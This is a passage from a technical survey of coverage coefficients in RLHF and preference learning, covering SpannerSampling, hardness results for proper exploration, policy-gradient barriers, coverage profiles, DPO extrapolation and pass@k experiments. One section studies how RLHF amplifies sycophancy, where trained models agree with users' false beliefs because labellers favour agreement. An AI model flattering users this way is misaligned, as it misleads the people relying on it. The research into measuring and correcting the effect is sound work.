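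Setting these gaps to zero limits the computation needed for sampling. A fitted reward can be badly wrong where there are few labels, and a policy based on it could have a far larger coverage coefficient than π*_β. For directions that pass the test, the error in the predicted gap is at most u(v) times the error in the weights, measured using Σ. The algorithm sets ν so that this product is at most β. The error therefore changes exp(gap/β) by at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7, so for most prompts and base responses, the ratio of the learner's policy to π_ref is within a constant factor of C_max(π*_β).

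### Sampling by rejection

The learner in step 4 can't sample from its new policy directly. Instead, it draws responses from π_ref, accepting each with probability proportional to exp(predicted gap/β), until it accepts one. The accepted responses follow the new policy's distribution exactly, as long as the acceptance probability never has to exceed 1.

In the two-response example with the true rewards and β = 0.1, the sampler always keeps the excellent response and keeps the ordinary one with probability e^−10 ≈ 0.000045. Of the responses it keeps, 69 per cent are excellent, the same share as under π*_β. On average it draws about 6,880 responses for each one it keeps, which equals the worst-case coverage coefficient.

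The algorithm has to allow a larger margin because it estimates both the reward and the normalizing constant. It sets its rejection threshold to 8e² · C_max(π*_β), about 59 times the coefficient. A trainer wouldn't know the coefficient in advance but could use its upper bound, exp(R_max/β), which would require more samples.

### Why coverage affects only the sampling cost

If we leave out constants and logarithms, SpannerSampling reaches an expected shortfall of ε with

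- (R_max²/β) · d²/min{ε, β} labels, and
- C_max(π*_β) · (R_max²/β²) · (number of labels)² samples from the base policy.

Doubling the coverage coefficient doubles the bound on samples and leaves the bound on labels unchanged.

The label bound doesn't depend on coverage because a d-dimensional space limits how many labelled pairs can point in new directions. Each labelled pair in the first phase multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + u(v)², which is more than 1 + ν², so the determinant grows at least exponentially in the number of labelled pairs, n. But the features have bounded length, so the determinant can't exceed a polynomial in n of degree d. The first phase therefore labels at most about d/ν² pairs, up to a logarithmic factor, however many responses the learner draws.

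Coverage determines how long the learner has to look. If π*_β uses some direction with probability p, the base policy uses it with probability at least p/C_max. The chance that π*_β gives a response in a direction the learner still considers uncertain is therefore at most of order

poly(d, 1/ν)/(number of prompts) + C_max(π*_β)/(draws per prompt).

More draws per prompt make the second term as small as necessary, and the extra draws need no labels.

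For large problems, the sampling bound is too large to be practical. In the two-response example, with one feature, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give about 1,000 labels and 7 × 10^11 samples. The lower bound and the sampling bound share the factor C_max but differ in their other factors, and Foster and colleagues leave open how far those can be reduced. With comparisons instead of scores, the number of labels is also multiplied by the usual factor exponential in R_max.

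The final policy also takes a lot of computation to use, because each answer requires another round of rejection sampling, with about C_max draws from the base policy. Training an ordinary policy to imitate its answers would avoid this sampling at deployment and need no further labels. Foster and colleagues prove that such imitation works for linear softmax policies, but the running time in their proof is polynomial in the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is not useful for full texts.

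The method also relies on a fixed feature map. Foster and colleagues expect that using extra samples to find representative responses will help other models too, but say the test for a new direction would have to change.

### Can a better training loss do the same?

XPO and online DPO explore by changing the training loss. In each round, they compute a new policy in the trained class and get labels for all the responses they sample from it. Foster and colleagues call a method proper if every response it submits for labelling is an unfiltered sample from some policy π_θ in the class. SpannerSampling is improper because it chooses which responses to label after examining them, and because its truncated policies lie outside the class. Selecting the best and worst of eight samples before asking for a label is also improper.

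They prove that no proper method can meet two limits at once if a conjecture called the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The first limit is that the number of labels is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The second is that the number of samples and the running time are polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ. The second limit is generous, since exp(1/β) is the largest possible coverage coefficient when R_max = 1. SpannerSampling meets both limits.

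The proof turns a learning problem into a logic puzzle called Max-k-DNF. A puzzle has d true-or-false variables and m clauses, and each clause requires particular values for up to k variables. The goal is to choose values that satisfy as many clauses as possible.

Each clause becomes a response. Its features are 1/k for a variable that must be true, −1/k for one that must be false, and 0 for the others. The weights θ lie between −1 and 1, and the sign of each weight sets its variable to true or false. For example, the clause "A is true and B is false" has features (½, −½). The weights (1, −1) satisfy it and give it reward 1, while the weights (1, 1) give it reward 0.

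A null response has most of the base probability, and the m clauses share the remaining exp(−1/β) equally. If θ fully satisfies a clause with k variables, with every relevant weight at 1 or −1, π_θ multiplies the clause's weight by exp(1/β), which cancels the factor of exp(−1/β). If θ violates any of the clause's conditions, the multiplier is at most exp((k − 1)/(kβ)), and the clause stays rare at small β. The probability that π_θ produces any clause is therefore at most about twice the share of clauses that θ satisfies, plus a small remainder, so the learner can draw informative responses only after it has found a good solution to the puzzle.

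Nobody can run the learner on this problem directly, because the true rewards depend on the unknown best solution. The proof instead runs it with a score of 0 for every response, which is correct for the null response but can be wrong for clauses. If the learner almost never draws a clause, the wrong scores hardly matter, so it must still output a good policy, whose weights solve the puzzle well. If it often draws clauses, the weights it was exploring with already satisfy many of them. The quality of the solution depends on how many labels the learner uses, so the argument works only for methods that need few labels.

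An improper method avoids this difficulty by drawing about exp(1/β) responses from the base policy, discarding the null ones and labeling the clauses it finds. A proper method that drew from the base policy would have to label the null responses too, which would take about exp(1/β) labels.

Unlike the bound based on the hidden response, this result would hold even if the learner saw exact log-probabilities, because the simulation can compute them from the puzzle. The restriction applies only to the policies used for exploration, so the final policy may take any form.

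### The hypothesis is false

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three variables. The randomized version extends the conjecture to algorithms that use random choices.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The randomized version of the hypothesis is also false, because a deterministic algorithm counts as a randomized one that ignores its random choices. The theorem about proper methods therefore rests on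 a false premise. The lower bound on the number of sampling queries still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on any assumption about 3-SAT.

But the proof about proper methods needs much less than the refuted hypothesis. It uses puzzles in which k grows like log d and 1/β like (log d)³. An efficient proper method, whose running time may be polynomial in exp(1/β), would then take time

2^(O((log d)³)).

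Such a running time is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The remaining step converts 3-SAT into a puzzle of the right kind. A known polynomial-time reduction first produces a puzzle with a gap between good and bad cases. The proof then widens the gap by combining about log n clauses at a time, which increases the number of clauses only to a quasi-polynomial size.

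So an efficient proper method would give a randomized quasi-polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT, and hence for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Foster and colleagues state their theorem under the stronger hypothesis, but the argument in their appendix also works if we assume only that no such algorithm exists.

The new 3-SAT algorithms come nowhere near this. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as a polynomial times

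2^(O(n · log log n/√(log n))).

For n = one million, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, this exponent is about 970,000, while (log n)³ is about 7,900. Fortnow also points out that a failed hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, and that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

The theorem thus still holds under a weaker assumption, which has been neither refuted nor proved. Even if that assumption is true, the theorem is about the worst case. It does not rule out proper methods that work well on the problems trainers actually face, or training losses that produce a different class of policies. Foster and colleagues suggest such losses as a question for further work and mention penalties other than KL, such as the one in χPO.

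### Coverage one token at a time

Finding a whole response can take an enormous amount of computation even when the base policy is nearly right at every step. The token-level coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of π*_β to π_ref for a single next token, over all positions and all possible beginnings of a response. If this ratio is at most 2, the coefficient for a whole response of H tokens can still be as large as 2^H, which is about a billion at H = 30.

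Suppose a response has 30 tokens, the base policy chooses the right token half the time at each position, and only the fully correct response has reward 1. The base policy produces that response about once in a billion draws. At β = 0.02, the regularized optimum produces it almost always, so the response-level coefficient is about a billion. SpannerSampling would need on the order of a billion draws if it were applied to whole responses.

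Foster and colleagues also give a version, MultiTurnSpannerSampling, that fits a policy for each token position, working backwards from the last to the first. It stores partial responses whose features are informative. The number of labels is polynomial in the number of features, H and the required accuracy. The number of token samples is polynomial in the number of labels and the token-level coefficient, and neither bound includes the response-level coefficient.

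The learner must be able to return to a stored partial response and continue from there. This is easy with a language model, since the trainer can feed the partial text back in. The algorithm doesn't need scores for partial responses, because it can complete them and have the whole response scored. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a mathematical proof.

The demanding requirement is that a linear softmax policy at each position can represent the regularized optimum. From the formula for π*_β, its next-token ratio is

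π*_β(a | beginning)/π_ref(a | beginning) = E[e^(r/β) | beginning, a] / E[e^(r/β) | beginning],

where the averages run over the base policy's ways of completing the response. The features of each partial response must therefore contain enough information to predict how well the base policy would finish it. A reward that is linear in the features doesn't ensure this, even if it is a sum of separate terms for each token.

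In the 30-token example, the requirement lets the learner recognize a correct beginning before it has received any positive reward. After a wrong token, both next tokens are equally worthless, so the difference between their features must be perpendicular to the true weights. After a correct beginning, the right token is better, so the difference can't be perpendicular to the true weights. It therefore has a direction that never occurs after a mistake, and the learner can notice that direction and continue from there.

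If the features don't have this property, learning from complete responses can still take exponentially long. Foster and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept, and its dependence on the other quantities is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

### Policy gradients and the base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study the case where features are not helpful in this way. Their lower bound, described earlier, is on the number of verdicts needed by any learner that receives only a right-or-wrong verdict on each complete response. Poor coverage in this case therefore increases the number of labels needed as well as the number of samples.

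The γ in their bounds is a margin. For some weight vector w* of length 1, the correct token's features must score at least γ higher than any other token's at every position where all the earlier tokens are correct. This condition doesn't restrict what happens after a mistake. The token-level result of Foster and colleagues requires the optimum to have a linear form after a mistake as well, so the two results don't conflict.

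The form of policy gradient they analyse is simple. In each round, a sampling policy q writes a response y, a checker returns r = 1 if it is correct and r = 0 otherwise, and the weights change by

η · r · ∇ log p_w(y|x),

where p_w is the model being trained and η is the step size. An incorrect response leaves the weights unchanged. A correct one produces exactly the update that supervised training would make if someone had supplied the answer. Training on outcome rewards is therefore supervised training on the prompts that the sampler happens to get right.

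This makes the role of coverage easy to see. With T correct answers supplied, and with a suitable adaptive step size, supervised training brings the average error down to about 1/(γ²T). If the sampler succeeds with probability α, only a fraction α of the T attempts provide an answer. For a constant step size, their theorem bounds the error on prompts where the sampler always has at least that chance by order

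N/(π_α · α · γ² · T),

where N is the length of the response and π_α is the share of such prompts. An adaptive step size removes the factor N.

"Always" means in every round, so if an update makes the correct response rarer in the sampler's output, the relevant α is the lowest value it reaches. The trained model's weights start at zero for simplicity, so the base model affects this analysis only through the sampler, and the theorem doesn't measure any benefit from starting with good weights.

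PPO and similar methods also multiply each update by a clipped ratio of the trained policy's probability to the sampler's. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu find that clipping this ratio to between 1/ζ and ζ worsens the bound by a factor of ζ². For ζ = 1.2, the same guarantee requires 44 per cent more attempts, a small increase compared with the effect of α.

The barrier appears when a trainer wants the model to succeed on prompts that the base model almost never gets right. Those prompts produce almost no updates. Training on other prompts can help because the weights are shared, but a supervised base model has already learned from many prompts of the same kind. In the worst case, getting below the base model's average error takes exponentially many verdicts in N.

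Poor coverage is hard to fix with better pre-training. Randomly guessing an N-token answer, with k options per token, succeeds with probability k^−N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that no pre-training method can guarantee a substantially better chance on the hardest relevant prompts unless it has enough labelled examples to bring its average error down to about k^−N. Reinforcement learning would then have little left to fix.

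With step-level rewards, the checker evaluates the response after each token. The learner can therefore find the right first token, keep it and search for the second, instead of guessing the whole response at once. This reduces the worst-case factor from k^N to N·k. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's experiments, when the base model's success probability on a prompt started near zero, it stayed there under outcome rewards but rose under step-level rewards.

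These rewards require a checker that can recognize a correct beginning. This is easy when there is only one correct response and the checker has access to it. But many beginnings could lead to a correct proof or program, and a checker that rejects an unusual one may stop the learner from finding a better response.

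## What does a coverage coefficient leave out?

The coverage coefficient compares only the probabilities that two policies assign to responses, so a small value isn't always a good sign, even though most of the difficulties described so far grow with the coefficient. It can be small because the data are good or because the target policy would be only a small improvement, and it can be large because of differences in wording that don't matter.

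### A modest target is easy to cover

In the two-response example, the base policy gives the excellent response with probability 0.0001, and the regularized optimum at β = 0.1 has a coverage coefficient of about 6,880. Doubling β to 0.2 lowers the weight of the excellent response from 0.0001 × e^10 to 0.0001 × e^5 ≈ 0.0148. The coefficient falls to about 146, but the optimum now gives the excellent response only 1.5 per cent of the time.

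| β | Probability of the excellent response under π*_β | C_max(π*_β) | Net value of π*_β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.998% | about 10,000 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 68.8% | about 6,880 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | about 146 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7 | 0.0002 |

The data are the same in every row. The base policy still produces the excellent response once in 10,000 draws, and a policy that always produces it has a coefficient of 10,000. Reading the coefficient as the number of draws needed to find a good response by chance is therefore risky. At β = 0.2, a batch of 146 draws contains the excellent response with probability 1.5 per cent, the same probability with which π*_β produces it.

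The optimum gives the excellent response at least half the time only if β is below 1/ln(9,999), or about 0.109. If the response's base probability were 10^−12, β would have to be below 0.036.

Huang, Li and colleagues treat this effect as a benefit of regularization, because the cap lets a learner discard policies before seeing any data. At β = 0.2, this step removes every policy that gives the excellent response more than about 1.5 per cent of the time. That makes π*_β easier to learn, but it also removes the policies that a trainer seeking the excellent response would want. Coefficients computed at different values of β are for different target policies, so comparing them can't show which of two data sets is better.

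### One number for many prompts

Suppose the target policy always gives one particular response to each prompt. On 99 per cent of prompts, the base policy gives that response half the time, so the ratio is 2. On the other 1 per cent, the base policy gives that response one time in a million. The worst-case coefficient is then a million, and the average coefficient is about 10,000.

Neither number describes a typical prompt. Ten draws per prompt would find the target response on 98.9 per cent of all prompts, but finding it on half of the hard ones would take about 693,000 draws per prompt. The average coefficient overstates the difficulty of the easy prompts by a factor of 5,000 and understates that of the hard ones by a factor of 100. Reporting the median, which is 2, would hide the hard prompts, which may be the ones the trainer most wanted to improve.

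The same problem affects pass@k, the average over problems of the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with k. But *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that the average failure rate falls only like k^(−α) if the density of success probabilities p behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also proves the converse, that if the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law in k, many problems must have success probabilities close to zero.

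If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). After 100 attempts, the model has solved 99 per cent of the problems at least once, and nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with a success probability below 5 per cent. Yet if each problem has one correct response, the coverage coefficient for a problem with success probability p is 1/p, and its average over problems is infinite.

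### Average closeness is not coverage

A fuller description would say how often the ratio is large. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model π̂ for a target policy π as

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N, with y drawn from π.

Lower values are better. In the example with two kinds of prompts, the profile is 1 up to N = 2, then 0.01 up to N = 1,000,000, and 0 after that, so it shows both groups.

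The profile gives upper and lower bounds on the shortfall of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at most half of the target's responses have a ratio of M or more, then 2M · ln(1/ε) draws are enough to come within Cov_M + ε of the target's expected reward. With M = 3 and ε = 0.01, 28 draws per prompt guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.02 in the example. For some reward function, however, best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N, so the hard prompts could leave a shortfall of 0.005 even with 500,000 draws.

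Chen and colleagues use the profile to study pre-training, where the target is π_D, the distribution that produced the training text. Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, which equals a constant plus the KL divergence of π_D from the model, and this divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio. In the example it is 0.99 × ln 2 + 0.01 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.82. A second model with a ratio of 2.28 on every prompt would have the same KL divergence but no hard prompts.

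A low KL divergence does limit the profile, through the inequality Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1), but the logarithm makes the limit weak. With a KL divergence of 0.82, the bound reaches 0.01 only when N is about 10^36, although the profile itself reaches 0.01 just above N = 2. The bound gets worse for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens.

Cross-entropy can even improve while coverage gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs by imitating a demonstrator. In 90 per cent of the graphs the demonstrator chose among the valid paths by one rule, and in 10 per cent by the opposite rule. The prompt indicated which rule applied, but only through a pattern too difficult for the models to learn during fine-tuning. KL divergence fell throughout training, while the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse.

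To see why in a simplified calculation, suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and splits its probability between the two paths that the rules would select.

| Probability of common and rare path | KL divergence | Cov_5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The second model has the lower loss, but it gives the right path only one time in ten on the rarer graphs. In the experiment, the profile predicted success within N attempts better than KL divergence did for large N, and about equally well for small N.

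### Why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

Training on cross-entropy nevertheless tends to produce good coverage because the loss is logarithmic. A model that gives a training example 1,000 times too little probability loses about 6.9 in log-likelihood on that example. If it does this on 1 per cent of a million examples, it loses about 69,000 in total. Chance gains on the other examples can offset only a limited amount, which depends on how rich the model class is. The model with the highest likelihood therefore can't give many examples far too little probability.

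The resulting bound on Cov_N has two terms. One shrinks as the amount of data grows and, more slowly, as ln N grows. The other accounts for responses too rare to be learned from the training data. Neither contains an explicit factor for the length of the text or the largest possible ratio, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length. The proof assumes that the class of models contains π_D.

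Rare responses can affect the KL divergence much more than Cov_N. Suppose a response makes up 0.0001 of the training distribution and the model is trained on 10,000 examples. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the examples contains it, in which case the best-fitting model gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.0001 for any N above 1.

This is excellent coverage of the training text, but it may be useless for preference learning if the missing response is the one that a better policy would give. Chen and colleagues prove that if the training distribution gives a good response at least one time in M, poor coverage is at most M times as common under the better policy as under the training distribution. In this example, the bound is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 when M = 10, but it rises to 1 when M = 10,000 and so guarantees nothing.

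Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length in a second graph experiment. About 94 per cent of the graphs were easy, and most of the rest required a rule that the model couldn't learn from the data it had. When they increased the number of intermediate steps from 8 to 24, the final KL divergence grew in proportion, but the coverage profile didn't change. They designed both tasks to separate the two measures, so we can't infer from the results how often loss and coverage diverge when developers pre-train large models.

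They also propose ways to improve coverage. For a simplified model with fixed features, they prove that coverage under ordinary stochastic gradient descent can worsen as the text gets longer, because some prompts produce very large gradients and require a learning rate that is too low for the others. Dividing each update by roughly the size of its gradient removes the dependence on length. Another method keeps adjusting the weights while the model writes, using the tokens it has just produced.

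One proposed method for choosing among saved checkpoints is a tournament. For each checkpoint, the trainer measures how often each rival gives a held-out example at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. The winner is the checkpoint for which the highest of these rates is lowest. In the first graph experiment, this method chose better checkpoints for repeated sampling than picking the lowest KL divergence did. The evidence for the other interventions is theoretical.

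### What responses have in common

A density ratio treats every wording as a separate response. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly half the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and the target policy always gives one of those wordings. The ratio for the full text is 2,000, but the ratio for the answer is 2. Chen and colleagues note that coverage of answers is enough if only the answer matters. They leave open how to define a "semantic" form of coverage that reflects what a model has learned about the similarities between texts.

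Shared features can make an even larger difference, because they let a learner find a response that the data never contain. Song and colleagues illustrate this with the three responses described earlier, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The base policy gives each a probability of one third, but the labelled pairs contain only the first two. The printed reward weights, (10, 1), make the first response the best, which contradicts their conclusion. Reversing the weights to (1, 10) corrects the example, because the rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10, and the third response is the best.

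The second response beats the first with probability σ(4.5) ≈ 0.989, so with enough labels DPO learns a reward gap of 4.5 between them. Because the features are evenly spaced, a linear reward must rise by another 4.5 from the second response to the third, so DPO's implicit reward is highest for the third response.

At β = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Response | In the labelled data | Before training | After training |
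|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| Second | Yes | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| Third | No | 33.3% | 98.9% |

The policy now rarely gives either of the responses that labellers compared. That is correct here, but in the earlier counterexample the same pattern was a sign that DPO was shifting probability to a bad response. A falling probability for preferred responses therefore isn't enough to tell whether training has gone wrong.

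Song and colleagues tested this with 100 responses described by 16 features, using 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from 50 of the responses. The best response wasn't among those 50, but both DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward raised its probability, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. When responses share no features, as in their simulation with unrelated responses, nothing directs probability that moves outside the data toward good responses.

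Extrapolation fails if the absent response has a relevant feature that never varies in the data. The example could have a third feature, equal to 1 for the third response and 0 for the other two. This feature might represent a fluent false claim and have a weight of −20, which would make the third response's true reward −10. The labelled pairs contain no information about this weight. DPO's gradient depends on the difference in features within each pair, so if the learned weight starts at zero, it stays there, and training still favours the third response.

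Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, note that a learner can't identify the true reward weights if the features it sees don't span the whole space. They expect such gaps in practice because prompts have limited diversity. Instead of requiring a full span, their guarantee assumes that the part of any feature vector outside the span of the training features shrinks as the data grow. This is reasonable for new prompts that resemble old ones, but it would fail in the example above, however many labels the trainer collected.

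The linear form may also be wrong. Suppose the feature that varies is length, and that a medium answer is better than a short one but a long answer is worse than both. The comparisons of short and medium answers are the same as before, so DPO still gives the long answer 98.9 per cent of the time. Feature coverage can't detect this error, because the feature coefficient for this policy is about 0.05, which would normally suggest excellent coverage.

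A neural network also learns its features during training, and similar texts can interfere with each other. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds that DPO tends to lower the probability of a preferred response when the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses are similar. It measures this similarity by summing the representations of each response's tokens, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Training on pairs with a high score is more likely to move probability to other responses, whether or not they are good.

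### Well-covered data with the wrong labels

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base policy agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. Every policy then has a coverage coefficient of at most 2. If labellers prefer the agreeing response in 60 per cent of comparisons, the learned reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher for agreeing than for correcting. At β = 0.1, the optimal regularized policy for this reward agrees 98.3 per cent of the time. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of the labellers' bias more precise but would not remove the bias.

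Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism under the assumption of unlimited data and exact optimization. For any behaviour that a response either has or lacks, let q be its frequency under the base policy. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over responses that show the behaviour and m₀ the average over those that don't. Training on the reward r changes the frequency by

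q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

In the example, this is an increase of 48 percentage points, but at β = 1 it would be only 10. Stronger regularization therefore limits both the damage from biased labels and the benefit of correct ones.

A majority for the agreeing response doesn't always produce a biased reward. When β is large, the bias depends on the average log-odds with which agreeing responses beat correcting ones. If agreement wins 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 2 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.21 and the learned reward favours correction.

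To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They then scored the responses with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Coverage can't explain the higher scores, because the test included equal numbers of both kinds of response. But the scores may also reflect the reward models' own errors, so the test doesn't measure how biased the labellers were.

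They propose subtracting a penalty of β · ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing responses whenever this number is positive. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that training would otherwise produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. In the example, the penalty is 0.405 and the policy goes back to agreeing half the time. The penalty prevents training from making the problem worse, but it doesn't make the model more truthful than the base policy. The trainer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs.

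Even labellers who report their preferences faithfully can mislead a learner if they disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies what happens when each user follows a separate Bradley-Terry model but training fits a single reward to all of them. Suppose there are two groups of users, and each user prefers A to B with probability σ(5 · (utility of A − utility of B)).

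| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 0.21 | 0.37 | 51.4% |

B gives users more utility on average, but A wins more comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for A. The sigmoid flattens at large differences, so the strength of the minority's preference for B barely affects the comparisons. Collecting more comparisons of A and B won't change the result.

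Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy. They take its limit as the number of comparisons goes to infinity, assuming every response has a positive chance of appearing in the data. If each user makes only one comparison and the multiplier in the sigmoid is 5, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about 2.5. For RLHF and DPO with a limit on KL divergence, the worst case can grow exponentially with that multiplier. A method designed to find the minimax winner comes close to the best possible guarantee.

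*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result, that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the different types of labeller in a mixed group. A trainer would need rankings of three or more responses to do that.

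## What do experiments on language models show?

Nobody can compute the coverage coefficient of a real language model, because the optimal policy depends on the reward of every possible response. Experimenters instead use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k requires automatic checking, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where answers are marked right or wrong rather than compared by human preference.

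### How pass@k relates to coverage

Let s be the probability that the base policy answers a problem correctly. To estimate pass@k for that problem, experimenters draw n responses, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k),

which is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include a correct one. If one response in 1,024 is correct, the estimate is 25 per cent at k = 256 and 100 per cent at k = 1,024.

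If a correct answer earns reward 1 and any other earns 0, the regularized optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). It keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. Its worst-case coverage coefficient is

exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s · exp(1/β)),

which approaches 1/s as β shrinks. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1 it is already 99.6. Pass@k at large k therefore gives a rough idea of how many problems have a coefficient below k.

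Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, calculate that after 1,024 failures in a row, s could still be as high as about 0.29 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The coefficient is then at least about 340.

Pass@k also treats all correct responses alike, although preference labels often distinguish between them.

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) goes too far in treating pass@k as an upper bound on the solutions that reinforcement learning can reach. Training samples each problem repeatedly while the model changes, and an update on one problem can raise the success rate on another.

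### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model took shape with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of them trained on automatically checked answers. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

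The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Longer training widened the gap for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
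|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

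The narrowing isn't universal even in these data. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and models trained with three of them slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. All six beat it on MATH500, an easier test, though by at most 1.2 points.

A decline at large k is odd in theory. The exact regularized optimum raises the odds of success on every training problem, so its pass@k on those problems can't be lower than the base model's at any k. Yue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their main comparison of algorithms. When they added one with a coefficient of β = 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower. With that penalty, the exact optimum would almost always solve a problem that the base model solves once in 10^400 attempts. Real training stops very far from that optimum, so the decline has to come from limited sampling,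 imperfect optimization or the effect of some problems on others.

Limited sampling matters because of how the most common algorithm works. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of responses to each problem and gives response i the weight

(rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that if every response in the group fails, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With s = 0.01 and groups of eight, this happens 92 per cent of the time. Online DPO stalls in the same way when both responses in a pair are the ordinary one, and the policy-gradient theorems of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe the resulting barrier.

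Updates from easier problems can lower the probability of a rare solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that losses in pass@k at large k concentrate on problems the base model rarely solves, with success probabilities between about 0.2 and 10 per cent. If the success probability on such a problem falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, pass@256 drops from 92 to 23 per cent. A fall from 90 to 9 per cent barely changes pass@256, though it matters far more to a user.

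### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

Some critics think the base models' lead at large k is partly luck. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved every problem. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random would solve 98.7 per cent of them with 128 attempts.

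Multiple-choice tests are worse for measuring reasoning over many attempts, because random guessing on a four-option question succeeds within 16 attempts 99 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues find that training lowered pass@1024 from 100 to 97.5 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but this drop is very weak evidence of lost reasoning ability.

Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems with a success probability of at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

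pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1 all thresholds count equally, but at k = 256 about 92 per cent of the weight is on thresholds below τ = 0.01. Across five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, the base model solved an average of 14.9 per cent of problems at least a fifth of the time, while the best trained model solved 33.6 per cent. At a threshold of four fifths, the base model solved 1.1 per cent and the best trained model 23.3 per cent.

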